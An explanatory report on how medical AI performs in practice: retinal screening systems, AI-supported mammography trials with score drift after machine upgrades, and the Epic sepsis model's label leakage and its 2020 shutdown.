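Of the 819 people with both a software result and a reference grade, 198 had more than mild retinopathy. The software flagged 173 of them, including all 16 with proliferative disease. After statistical adjustment, its sensitivity was 87.2% and its specificity 90.7%, against targets of 85% and 82.5%. An almost identical version had reached 97% sensitivity in a laboratory study, where experts based the reference grades on the same narrow photographs that the software received.

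The software gave a result for 96.1% of the 852 people with a reference grade. This took extra work from operators, because only 64.7% of patients had readable photographs on the first attempt and 23.6% needed eye drops. Ten of the 33 people without a result had more than mild retinopathy. The clinics would find 183 of 208 cases (88%) if all ten went on to have an eye examination, and 173 (83%) if none did.

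A negative result does not rule out other eye diseases. Eleven people in the trial had an enlarged hollow in the optic disc, a possible sign of glaucoma, and the software did not flag six of them. The software was not designed to detect glaucoma, but a patient who takes "negative" to mean healthy eyes may skip an examination that would have found it.

### Rejecting too many images

Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, tested the software on 875 patients at a diabetes hospital in Karlsburg, Germany. The software rejected the photographs of 26.1% of patients, and staff could not obtain images for another 10.5%, so only 63.4% received a result.

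The researchers wanted to imitate a busy practice without an ophthalmologist, so they did not allow new photographs after a rejection or eye drops, which can in rare cases trigger acute glaucoma. Their success rate of 63.4% is close to the 64.7% of American patients who succeeded on the first attempt, which suggests that most of the difference between the two studies comes from the lack of retakes and drops. The German group also included children and people who had already had laser treatment for retinopathy, and the FDA's authorisation does not cover either group.

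Ophthalmologists who looked at the same photographs mostly agreed with the rejections. Images that the software refused but the ophthalmologists could read made up only 5.1% of all available images. The main obstacles were small pupils and cataract, a clouding of the lens. The software rejected about 60% of patients whose cataracts impaired the view of the retina. In a subgroup whose pupils the researchers measured, only 32% of those with pupils under 3 millimetres received a result. Practice also affected the rejection rate. One medical student's rate fell from 46.9% on the first day to zero on the fourth, then rose to 18.8% after a break of more than six months.

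Patients without a result were often the ones who most needed an examination. Of 63 people with severe retinopathy in the left eye, 37% had no usable set of photographs to submit, compared with 10.5% of all patients. A clinic that excludes patients without a result from its accuracy figures therefore omits some of its sickest patients.

A larger study from the same hospital, *Customizing AI-based screening with real-world data* (Poschkamp, Kantz and colleagues, 2025), compared IDx-DR with ophthalmologists' examinations of 1,716 patients. Some of these patients probably took part in both studies. Sensitivity for more than mild retinopathy was 90.2% among patients with a result, but fell to 52.7% when the researchers counted diseased patients without a result as missed.

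They also tested RetCAD, which scores every available image and flags those of poor quality. The table shows what would happen if ophthalmologists examined every patient with a positive result, plus those for whom IDx-DR gave no result or RetCAD had no image.

| Software | Patients sent to an ophthalmologist | Severe cases missed |
|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR | 900 | 2 |
| RetCAD, manufacturer's threshold | 369 | 13 |
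| RetCAD, lower threshold | 766 | 2 |

With the manufacturer's threshold, RetCAD saved more than 500 examinations but missed 11 more severe cases. With the lower threshold, it did as well as IDx-DR on severe disease and made fewer referrals. However, the researchers chose that threshold using the same patients, so it may work less well on new ones.

Other clinics have reported rejection rates between the American and German figures. In *Accuracy of Autonomous Artificial Intelligence-Based Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Real-Life Clinical Practice*, IDx-DR rejected 209 of 1,350 patients (15%). EyeArt, a competing system that the FDA cleared in 2020, could read images from 90% of patients at primary care sites on the first attempt and from 97% when staff used drops where needed (Tran, Estevez and colleagues, 2025, *Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence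 for Diabetic Retinopathy*).

In Thailand, nine primary care sites used a deep-learning system from Google, whose retinal software is known as Automated Retinal Disease Assessment (ARDA). An overview in the trade journal Retinal Physician reports that 8% to 39% of images were rejected and lists poor lighting and slow connections among the difficulties. Specialists disagreed with many of the software's decisions, unlike in Karlsburg. Tran and colleagues report that the software classified more images as unreadable than retina specialists did, and that specialists reviewed 602 referred images and thought only 64% needed referral. An unnecessary referral can mean a long journey for a patient in a rural district.

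### Accepting images that humans cannot read

A check can also be too lenient. Duggal, Chauhan and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, tested three commercial systems on 250 patients in northern India and chose the most accurate. Its developer spent four months improving it, partly so that it could detect macular oedema. An optometrist then used it with a low-cost camera, without eye drops, on 343 patients at a community health centre in Punjab.

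The software rejected 4 of 686 eyes, while human graders found 50 unreadable. Its quality check recognised 8% of the images that the graders could not read. Of the 50 unreadable eyes, 21 had cataracts, and the software accepted all 21. A clinic that looked only at how often the system gave a result would have thought it excellent, because it gave one for 99.5% of eyes.

Some diagnostic results were also poor. Sensitivity was 78.9% for retinopathy that needed referral and 26.5% for macular oedema (about 9 of 34 eyes). Duggal and colleagues also report a sensitivity of 99.6% for retinopathy of any severity, but this cannot be right. The software flagged 124 eyes and the graders found disease in 189, so sensitivity was at most 66%. Duggal and colleagues appear to have swapped the 99.6% with the specificity, which they give as 64.7%.

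The diagnostic algorithm, not the quality check, was at fault for the missed oedema, because graders diagnosed it from exudates visible in the same photographs. Some oedema leaves no clear sign even in a sharp, well-lit photograph, so an image can pass any quality check and still lack the evidence needed for a diagnosis. In the American trial, OCT scans showed oedema at the centre of the macula in 19 people, and the reading centre recognised only six of them from photographs. IDx-DR did flag 16 of the 19 for referral, possibly because they had other signs of retinopathy.

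*The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care* (Krogh, Ørskov and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem in ten Danish practices. The study used RetinaLyze, which relies on an older kind of machine learning and has a grey result for images of insufficient quality. RetinaLyze never gave that result, although two experts judged 18.6% of the images unreadable. That figure is on the high side because an image counted as unreadable if either expert rejected it. RetinaLyze detected 14 of 19 diseased images overall and 12 of 15 when the researchers removed the unreadable ones. With so few diseased images, the study cannot show how much a stricter quality check would have helped.

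### Eight systems on the same patients

These studies used different cameras, patients and definitions of disease, so their accuracy figures do not show which software is best. *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues, 2025) compared systems directly, using records from the English national screening programme. Eight of the 25 invited vendors took part, but the vendors of IDx-DR and ARDA did not.

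The data covered 201,438 screening visits in North East London in 2021 and 2022. Staff had widened the patients' pupils before taking the photographs. Each system processed the images on a secure server without access to the human grades, and the researchers compared its results with the final grade from up to three trained graders. They counted an unreadable image or a technical failure as a positive result, because the programme would send both to a human grader, like any other positive result.

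In the results table, "referable" disease means retinopathy or macular damage serious enough for possible referral to a hospital. The last column is calculated from the published percentages and covers about 5,600 visits whose images the human graders finally classed as ungradable.

| System | Referable disease detected | Proliferative disease detected | False positives among patients with no retinopathy | Ungradable visits cleared as negative |
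|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEC | 98.7% | 99.5% | 61.4% | about 16% |
| EyeArt | 98.2% | 99.4% | 26.4% | about 4% |
| Eyecheckup | 95.8% | 97.5% | 50.6% | about 23% |
| OphtAI | 89.8% | 95.8% | 13.2% | about 44% |
| DRISTi | 87.2% | 98.7% | 38.9% | about 35% |
| Remidio | 87.0% | 97.1% | 8.6% | about 49% |
| MONA | 84.2% | 96.8% | 4.3% | about 64% |
| Retmarker | 83.7% | 97.7% | 18.2% | about 44% |

All eight systems detected nearly all of the most dangerous disease. For moderate to severe retinopathy that had not yet become proliferative, sensitivity ranged from 96.7% to 99.8%. Most misses were cases of mild retinopathy with macular damage, for which sensitivity ranged from 79.5% to 98.3%. Human graders also disagree more often about mild disease. Among 18,887 visits by patients with referable disease and good eyesight, each system cleared between 5 and 24 visits that had led to an urgent referral.

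The false-positive rate determines how much work the software saves. MONA would remove 77% of visits from the human grading queue, compared with 26% for NEC. But MONA also cleared the largest share of ungradable visits. Under the programme's rules, a senior grader reviews such patients for possible referral to a hospital, whereas after a negative result the programme would only invite them to the next routine screening. The software may be able to read some images that people cannot, but the comparison has no independent diagnosis for these patients to confirm this.

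Each system's sensitivity for moderate to proliferative retinopathy usually varied by less than two percentage points across ethnic groups, sexes and levels of deprivation. False positive rates varied more, and the systems differed in which groups they flagged more often. Among patients without referable disease, EyeArt flagged 36% of White patients and 48% of Black patients, while DRISTi flagged 54% of White patients and 38% of Black patients. Age made a larger difference, with DRISTi flagging 25% of such patients aged 30 to 44 and 66% of those aged 75 or over.

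Human graders, who are the fallback for the software, also do worse with older patients. In records from two London programmes, the first human grader correctly referred 99.4% of patients under 30 with active proliferative disease but only 91.7% of those aged 75 or over. Cataracts and small pupils obscure the retina for both software and people, so a second reading of the same photograph is least reliable for older patients, who most often need one.

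An eye chart measures vision independently of the photograph. Rudnicka and colleagues tried a rule that also sent patients to human grading if their vision was 6/12 or worse, about half of normal sharpness. With this rule, the lowest sensitivity for referable disease among the eight systems rose from about 84% to 87%, and the lowest share of visits needing a human grader rose from 23% to 35%.

The comparison used old images, so it did not test what would happen if the programme acted on the software's results. The final human grade can also be wrong, especially because most visits that the first grader classed as healthy were not graded a second time. Vendors that expected poor results may have chosen not to take part. Retinal Physician summarises an earlier comparison on images from 23,724 American veterans, in which the sensitivity of seven unnamed systems ranged from 51% to 86%.

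### From referral to examination

Patients often miss separate eye appointments, and screening them during an ordinary diabetes appointment can avoid this problem. Retinal Physician describes a randomised trial in young people with diabetes in which everyone offered AI screening on the spot completed an eye examination, compared with 22% of those referred to an eye care provider. But patients who get a positive result or no result still have to see an eye care provider separately.

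In the Indian study, the researchers reached 28 of the 64 referred patients by telephone. Nine had gone to their referral, five of them to facilities that offered no eye care. Of the 19 who had not gone, 11 gave the harvest as the reason. The Danish study required all 220 patients to have a second examination, whatever the software's result. The researchers telephoned patients to arrange appointments and paid their travel costs, but 37 never had the examination.

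Suppose that 100 patients have retinopathy and the software cannot read the images of 26. With a sensitivity of 87% on the other 74, it finds about 64. If half of the 26 attend a follow-up examination that detects every case, that finds another 13, so screening detects about 77 of the 100. In the abstention formula, the 13 who do not attend count as errors of the fallback, however good the ophthalmologist is.

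In Poschkamp and colleagues' study, 313 people had more than mild retinopathy. IDx-DR flagged 165 of them, cleared 18 and gave no result for 130.

| Patients without a result who attend | Found in the example (of 100) | Found in Karlsburg (of 313) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 165 (53%) |
| Half | 77 | 230 (73%) |
| All | 90 | 295 (94%) |

These totals include every patient the software flags, but a flag does not save a patient's sight unless the patient goes to an eye doctor. If only half of the 64 flagged patients in the example go as well, about 45 of the original 100 are examined.

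Clinics can avoid part of this loss by getting a readable photograph at the first visit. If retakes and eye drops cut the number of patients without a readable photograph from 26 to 4, roughly the rate in the American trial, the software would find about 84 of the 100, assuming it is equally accurate on the additional images. If half of the remaining four attended an examination, the total found would be about 86, compared with 77 before.

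## Breast cancer screening: using a risk score to decide how many radiologists read

In most breast screening with AI, a radiologist still reads every mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), and the software's score affects how much attention it gets. A low score alone does not clear a woman, but it can mean that only one radiologist reads her mammogram, when a second might have seen a cancer that the first missed.

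Most organised programmes in Europe use double reading. As *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* explains, two radiologists read each examination, and if they disagree or both find something suspicious, a consensus meeting or an arbitrator usually decides the result. A woman with a suspicious finding is recalled for further tests. Radiologists are scarce, and double reading takes a lot of their time even though fewer than 1% of examinations contain a cancer. It also misses many cancers; *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites German figures showing that screening found only about 70% of them from 2011 to 2016.

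### The MASAI trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial tested whether software could pick out the examinations that need a second radiologist. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers at four Swedish sites randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or AI-supported reading. In the AI group, software scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas on the images.

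According to Knowt's *MASAI Trial*, a set of study notes on the trial's interim results, 92% of examinations in the AI group had a single reader. If the other 8% had two, 100 examinations would need 108 readings instead of 200, a saving of 46%. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports a saving of 44%.

The interim analysis covered the first 80,033 women. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, reports detection rates of 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without, a difference that could still have been due to chance. By the end of the trial, the rates were 6.4 with AI and 5.0 without.

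Detection rates do not show how many cancers the radiologists missed, because doctors usually find a missed cancer only when the woman develops symptoms. They call it an interval cancer if they diagnose it after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Interval cancers tend to be more aggressive than those found at screening.

Some interval cancers grow after the mammogram, so not all of them are reading errors. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) cites estimates that radiologists could have spotted 20–30% of interval cancers on the earlier images. In a randomised trial, both groups should have about the same number of fast-growing cancers, so a large difference in interval cancers would suggest a difference in reading.

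Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in The Lancet in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. They excluded 19 women from the analysis.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
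| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Large interval cancers (stage T2 or above) | 38 | 48 |
| Interval cancers of more aggressive subtypes | 43 | 59 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

### What the trial proved

The AI group had 11 fewer interval cancers among about 53,000 women. The ratio of the two rates is 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the data are compatible with a range from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the absolute difference as 21 fewer interval cancers per 100,000 women screened, with a confidence interval from 70 fewer to 28 more.

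MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin set in advance. The margin was a 20% increase in interval cancers, or about 35 more per 100,000 women. The upper end of the confidence interval was an 18% increase, just under the margin, so AI-supported reading passed. The trial therefore gives good evidence that Swedish radiologists could do 44% less reading without increasing interval cancers by as much as 20%.

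The trial did not prove that AI reduces interval cancers, although ecancer's report, based on The Lancet's press material, says AI reduces them by 12%. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, calls the reduction non-significant. There were fewer large and aggressive interval cancers, which is encouraging, but Gommers and colleagues report these numbers only descriptively.

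The increase in sensitivity is statistically firmer but harder to interpret. The trial calculated sensitivity as the cancers found at screening divided by those plus the interval cancers, which gives 338 of 420 in the AI group and 262 of 355 in the control group. Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other 65 would probably have been found at the next screening, so those women may have had earlier treatment. Others may be overdiagnoses, meaning cancers that would never have made the woman ill. Both raise the sensitivity figure. If the software mainly makes diagnoses earlier, the next screening round should find fewer cancers in the AI group.

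AI support had a similar effect across ages and breast densities. Dense tissue can hide tumours because both look white on a mammogram. In women with extremely dense breasts, sensitivity was 71.1% with AI and 60% without, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026). The trial used one AI product with one type of mammography machine, and its radiologists were moderately to highly experienced, so the results may not hold with other equipment or less experienced radiologists.

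### Software that checks the radiologist

The German PRAIM study tested a different arrangement, in which the software can challenge a radiologist's decision. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women at 12 screening sites from July 2021 to February 2023. The software, Vara MG, uses separate models for two tasks:

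- **Normal tag.** A model tuned to miss as few cancers as possible labels the least suspicious examinations "normal" in the radiologist's worklist. It tagged 56.7% of them.
- **Safety net.** A model tuned to avoid false alarms picks out the most suspicious 1.5%. The radiologist first reads the examination without help. If the radiologist dismisses it, the software shows an alert, highlights the suspicious region and asks for a second look.

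The remaining examinations, about two-fifths of the total, get neither a tag nor an alert. The alert appears only after the radiologist has made a decision, so it cannot influence the first reading, which limits automation bias. The normal tag is visible beforehand and can influence that reading.

The AI group consisted of 260,739 women for whom at least one of the two radiologists used the AI software. The safety net flagged 3,959 of their examinations. In 2,233 cases, a radiologist who had dismissed the examination saw the alert, and in 1,077 of those the radiologist changed the assessment. These changes led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues say that screening would otherwise have missed these cancers, although a second radiologist working without the software might have caught some of them. Radiologists rejected the other 1,156 alerts. Only follow-up over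 two to three years can show how many of those women had cancer.

After statistical adjustment, the detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The recall rates were nearly equal, at 37.4 and 38.3 per 1,000.

The adjustment is very important because the study did not randomly assign women to the groups. Radiologists chose whether to use the AI software for each examination, and they could see whether it had been tagged normal before choosing. Some read the tagged examinations with Vara and then switched to their usual program for the rest, partly because Vara at first lacked a synchronised zoom. This moved suspicious examinations into the control group. Eisemann and colleagues calculate that even a small preference of this kind could create a 13.6% difference in detection rates between two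 equally good methods.

They corrected for this by giving more weight to examinations that were about equally likely to be in either group, given the radiologists involved and whether the examination had a normal tag. Without the weighting, the detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0 per 1,000, and the AI group had more recalls (44.5 against 38.4). The conclusion that AI found more cancers without more recalls therefore depends on the statistical model. Several alternative analyses gave similar results, but unlike randomisation, they cannot rule out every unmeasured difference between the groups.

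More than half of the additional cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts, which may never become invasive. Its detection rate rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000. The detection rate for invasive cancer rose from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, an increase that could be due to chance. The study had no data on interval cancers. Vara funded the study and took part in its design, interpretation and writing.

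In Aberdeen, the GEMINI study placed the software after the human readers. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* explains that two radiologists read each examination and a third settled disagreements, all without seeing the software's output. If they decided not to recall a woman but the software flagged her examination, two or three senior readers looked again with the suspicious regions marked. This keeps the initial human readings independent of the software but adds work. SelectScience's *Pioneering study finds AI increases cancer detection by more than 10 percent* (2026) reports a 10.4% increase in detection. It also reports that workload could fall by more than 30%, but a programme would have to let the software replace some human reading to achieve that.

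### When a cancer gets a low score

The safety net cannot help a woman whose cancer the software misses, because it responds only to high scores. The marks on MASAI's images have a similar weakness, since they come from the same software as the score. The woman's main protection is the radiologist who still reads her examination.

According to Knowt's notes, that reader found 36 cancers among examinations with scores of 1 to 9 in MASAI's interim analysis, or 14.8% of those detected in the AI group. Screening would have missed these cancers if nobody had read the examinations. A second reader might have found more, and any cancers missed for lack of one would be included in the AI group's 82 interval cancers.

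In PRAIM's AI group, radiologists found 20 cancers among 154,891 examinations that the software tagged as normal, or 13 per 100,000. The software also scored the control group's examinations, but the radiologists who read them did not use it for their reports. They found 25 cancers among the 107,164 examinations that the software classed as normal, or 23 per 100,000. At that rate, radiologists would have found about 36 cancers among the AI group's normal-tagged examinations instead of 20.

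The tag may have made radiologists less careful. They spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged examinations and 30 seconds on those without a tag or alert, although clear images also take less time to read. But the groups had few cancers and different mixes of readers, so this comparison is only a reason to investigate further.

Human review of low-scoring examinations also leads to many recalls that find no cancer. Radiologists recalled 1,905 women in the AI group despite a normal tag and found 20 cancers, or one for every 95 recalls. Across the whole AI group, there were about seven recalls per cancer. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the examinations tagged normal, the detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, and the recall rate would have been 15% lower. This looks better on average, but the 20 women whose cancers the radiologists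 found would have received a normal result.

A Spanish trial tested such a workflow. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* reports that the software automatically classified low-risk examinations as normal, while two radiologists with AI support read the rest. The trial's paired design compared two strategies on the same examinations. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that the results came out in March 2026 and that radiologists read only about a third of examinations under the AI strategy.

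The trial's abstract, reproduced by France's Institut national du cancer, reports a 63.6% reduction in workload and a rise in detection from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000. The recall rate rose by 14.8% and failed its non-inferiority test. Detection and recalls both rose with ordinary digital mammography but stayed stable with tomosynthesis, which builds a three-dimensional image. If this strategy were used routinely, no human would read the images of a woman whose cancer received a low score, and her diagnosis would have to wait for symptoms or the next screening.

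England has chosen a more cautious design for its EDITH trial, which began in November 2026. At least one radiologist will read every examination, according to Zhang's report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验* (2026). CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports a cost of £10 million and an expected size of nearly 700,000 women over three years.

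### When new equipment changes the scores

Routing examinations by score works only if a given score keeps the same meaning. The University of Glasgow describes an evaluation of Mia, the product later used in GEMINI, carried out in north-east Scotland on about 55,000 past examinations. Mia's performance depended on the mammography machines and their software.

Mia ranked the examinations well, with an AUROC of 0.95. But at the threshold its manufacturer had set in advance, it would have recalled 47.7% of the women, while the screening service had recalled 5.0%. The manufacturer then calculated a threshold for the local machines. At the new threshold, Mia's recall rate jumped on four machines, each on a different date. Mia had not changed, but the dates matched an upgrade of the machines' own image software from version 1.7 to 1.8.

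Mia's monthly recall rate ranged from 8.3% to 13.2% before the upgrade and from 23.8% to 38.6% afterwards. The accuracy of the first human reader hardly changed, so radiologists' results would not have revealed the problem. Using separate thresholds for the two software versions reduced Mia's overall recall rate to 13.0%. The evaluation used old images, so no woman was affected.

In a programme that routes by score, an upward shift like this would send too many women to double reading. The extra work would be expensive but safe, and staff would soon notice it. A downward shift is more dangerous. Suppose screening could find 300 cancers a year and 85% of them normally score 10. If an upgrade lowers the scores so that only 70% do, another 45 women with cancer will have one reader instead of two. Most would still get a diagnosis, because a single radiologist finds most cancers. But a hospital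 might welcome the lighter workload, which would be the only immediate sign of the problem.

Later British experience suggests that other products can have problems like those in the Scottish case. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* evaluated Google's mammography software in the National Health Service (NHS). On past examinations, the software was more sensitive than the first human reader. When researchers ran it on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites without letting it affect care, its inputs differed enough from the earlier data that it needed new thresholds. AuntMinnieEurope's *Study AI still not ready for routine use in mammography* reports that AI software at a screening unit in Derby recalled more women and missed significantly more cancers than human readers did. It also reports that the UK National Screening Committee considers the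 evidence too weak to justify AI in the NHS programme.

### Detecting a shift without waiting for diagnoses

A programme can detect a sudden shift in scores by tracking them separately for each machine. If 8% of a machine's examinations normally score 10 and the figure drops to 4% in the week after an upgrade, the cause is probably the upgrade rather than a change in the women screened. This check does not require confirmed diagnoses. Gradual declines need more careful statistical tests.

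*Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* (Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that also corrects the scores. Several of the researchers worked for Mia's manufacturer. The method compares the distribution of scores from a new machine with the distribution from the machine used to set the threshold. If the top 8% of examinations scored above 0.6 on the old machine but above 0.4 on the new one, the method converts 0.4 on the new machine to 0.6 and adjusts the rest of the scale in the same way. The order of the examinations stays the same, but the old threshold again selects the intended share.

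They tested it on mammograms from British and Hungarian screening sites, using a model whose threshold was set on one make of scanner. On three other makes, the AUROC held up but the balance between sensitivity and specificity shifted. The worst case was an Italian-made scanner in Hungary, where sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 (0 for a useless test, 1 for a perfect one) was 0.295. The correction raised it to 0.651. The method also quickly restored the balance in a simulation of an image-processing update that sharpened the pictures.

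As few as 250 examinations from the new machine were enough for the correction. A machine that screens 4,000 women a year would produce that many in about three weeks. During that time, the programme could fall back on its established practice of having two radiologists read every examination from that machine.

The correction assumes that the new machine screens a similar mix of women. If the machine goes to a district with more cancer, scores should be higher, and forcing them to match the old distribution would hide some of the extra risk. The method also cannot repair a model that has become worse at ranking examinations. A programme still needs confirmed diagnoses to detect that decline, including interval cancers that may take two years to appear.

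Updates to the AI software can also shift scores. AuntMinnieEurope's *Attention turns to value of AI updates in breast screening* reports that a new version gave the highest score to a larger share of the cancers found at screening, but not of interval cancers. *Monitoring AI software updates in mammography* describes a way to compare versions before release by running each on fixed sets of test images from an external quality scheme for human readers. Those images would not have revealed the Scottish problem, because stored mammograms don't change when a hospital upgrades its machines.

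## The Epic sepsis model: false alarms, local thresholds and a shutdown

Sepsis software scores the same hospital patient every 15 or 20 minutes, whereas mammography software scores each examination once. A badly chosen threshold for sepsis alerts can therefore interrupt staff many times a day.

Each year there are about 49 million cases of sepsis, in which an infection makes the organs fail, and about 13 million people die of it, according to the international guideline *Surviving Sepsis Campaign* (2026). Early signs such as fever, a fast pulse and confusion are also common in other illnesses, and no single test can confirm sepsis or rule it out.

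Delays in treating sepsis matter because the damage continues until treatment works. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research linking each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality. The Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026) advise giving antibiotics ideally within an hour if sepsis is probable or the patient may be in septic shock, a dangerous collapse of the circulation. If sepsis is only possible, doctors should investigate quickly and give antibiotics within three hours if they are still concerned. They can hold off if infection is unlikely. The society rates the certainty of the evidence for these time limits as very low.

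Epic Systems sells electronic health record software and had 42% of the American acute care market in 2024, according to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*. Its sepsis model runs inside that software. Both versions of the model were learned from data, but neither is a deep network. This report includes the model because it is among the most widely installed disease predictors in the world and researchers have studied its failures closely.

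Version 1, released in 2018, is a penalised logistic regression. It multiplies each input *x* from the patient's record by a fixed weight *b*, adds up the products and converts the sum to a score from 0 to 100:

score = 100 / (1 + e^−(*b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …))

"Penalised" means that training discourages large weights, which makes the model less likely to fit chance patterns. Version 2, released in 2022, uses gradient-boosted trees. Each tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions about the record, such as whether the heart rate exceeds a certain value. The answers determine how much the tree adds to or subtracts from the score. Training adds one tree at a time to correct the errors of the trees before it. Hospitals can retrain version 2 on their own patients' records.

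### How version 1 echoed doctors' suspicions

In 2021, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reported the performance of version 1 of the Epic sepsis model in 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them. At an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations, catching 843 sepsis cases and missing 1,709, which gave it a sensitivity of 33% and a positive predictive value of 12%. The AUROC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

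Doctors had already started antibiotics in time for all but 183 of the 843 patients the model caught. Staff would have had to assess about 38 flagged patients to find one whose treatment the alert might have sped up.

In Malcom's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained the gap between the two AUROCs. Epic had trained the model on cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, and billing practices vary between hospitals and departments. Epic also set the start of sepsis at the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. The model therefore learned to predict when doctors would recognise sepsis and could not learn from cases they missed. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used an imprecise definition with little clinical meaning.

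Version 1 also used antibiotic orders as an input. These orders are good evidence of sepsis because doctors tend to prescribe antibiotics when they suspect an infection, but doctors learn nothing new from an alert that follows the order. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, call this label leakage. They measured it in 77,582 Michigan hospitalisations by discarding scores that came too late to be useful, taking an order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that doctors already suspected sepsis.

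| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any sign of suspicion | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Before doctors had placed any of these orders, the model did no better than chance. This matters because in 85% of the sepsis cases, doctors had placed at least one of them before the patient met the formal criteria.

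Label leakage explains only part of the decline, because hospitals also know less about a patient early in the stay. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographic data and past visits but no doctors' orders. Under the same restriction, its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, a smaller drop than the Epic model's, from 0.62 to 0.47.

A separate study, reported by Becker's Hospital Review, found that version 1 was slower to flag sepsis than two older scoring systems that do not use machine learning. Epic responded that organisations using the same model in other workflows had published results showing benefits for patients. Dutta and colleagues describe one such study, in which the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis were 44% lower after the alert was introduced. But the study identified sepsis from billing codes, and the campaign around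 the alert may have led staff to diagnose more mild cases, which would lower the death rate even if no more patients survived.

### The April 2020 shutdown

The University of Michigan was using version 1 when COVID-19 arrived. According to Singh in Piatek's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, nurses reported that sepsis alerts had risen to levels that "felt untenable". In April 2020, three to four weeks after the hospital admitted its first COVID-19 patient, its clinical AI committee switched the alerts off. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021), a letter Singh co-signed, attributes the false alerts to dataset shift. Before the pandemic, fever in a hospital patient was a useful sign of bacterial sepsis, but many patients now had fevers from a virus.

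In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) checked the nurses' impression by calculating how many alerts the model would produce at 24 hospitals with a threshold of 6 and at most one alert per patient per day. The table gives daily averages, combined across the hospitals, for selected weeks aligned to each hospital's first COVID-19 case.

| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
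|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| One week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| Two weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Five weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Between the first and fifth rows, alerts rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which removed many low-risk patients. This would raise the share of patients with an alert but not the total number of alerts, so the additional alerts must have come from newly admitted patients or from existing patients whose scores had risen. Some of these alerts may have been correct, because COVID-19 patients were often severely ill. The study did not measure accuracy, so it cannot show whether alerts rose because the model had become worse or because patients were sicker.

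Nurses at Michigan noticed the problem because the alerts were interrupting them, and no automatic monitor had flagged it. A committee with the authority to disable the model acted on the nurses' reports, and staff went back to the way they had looked for sepsis before the software existed.

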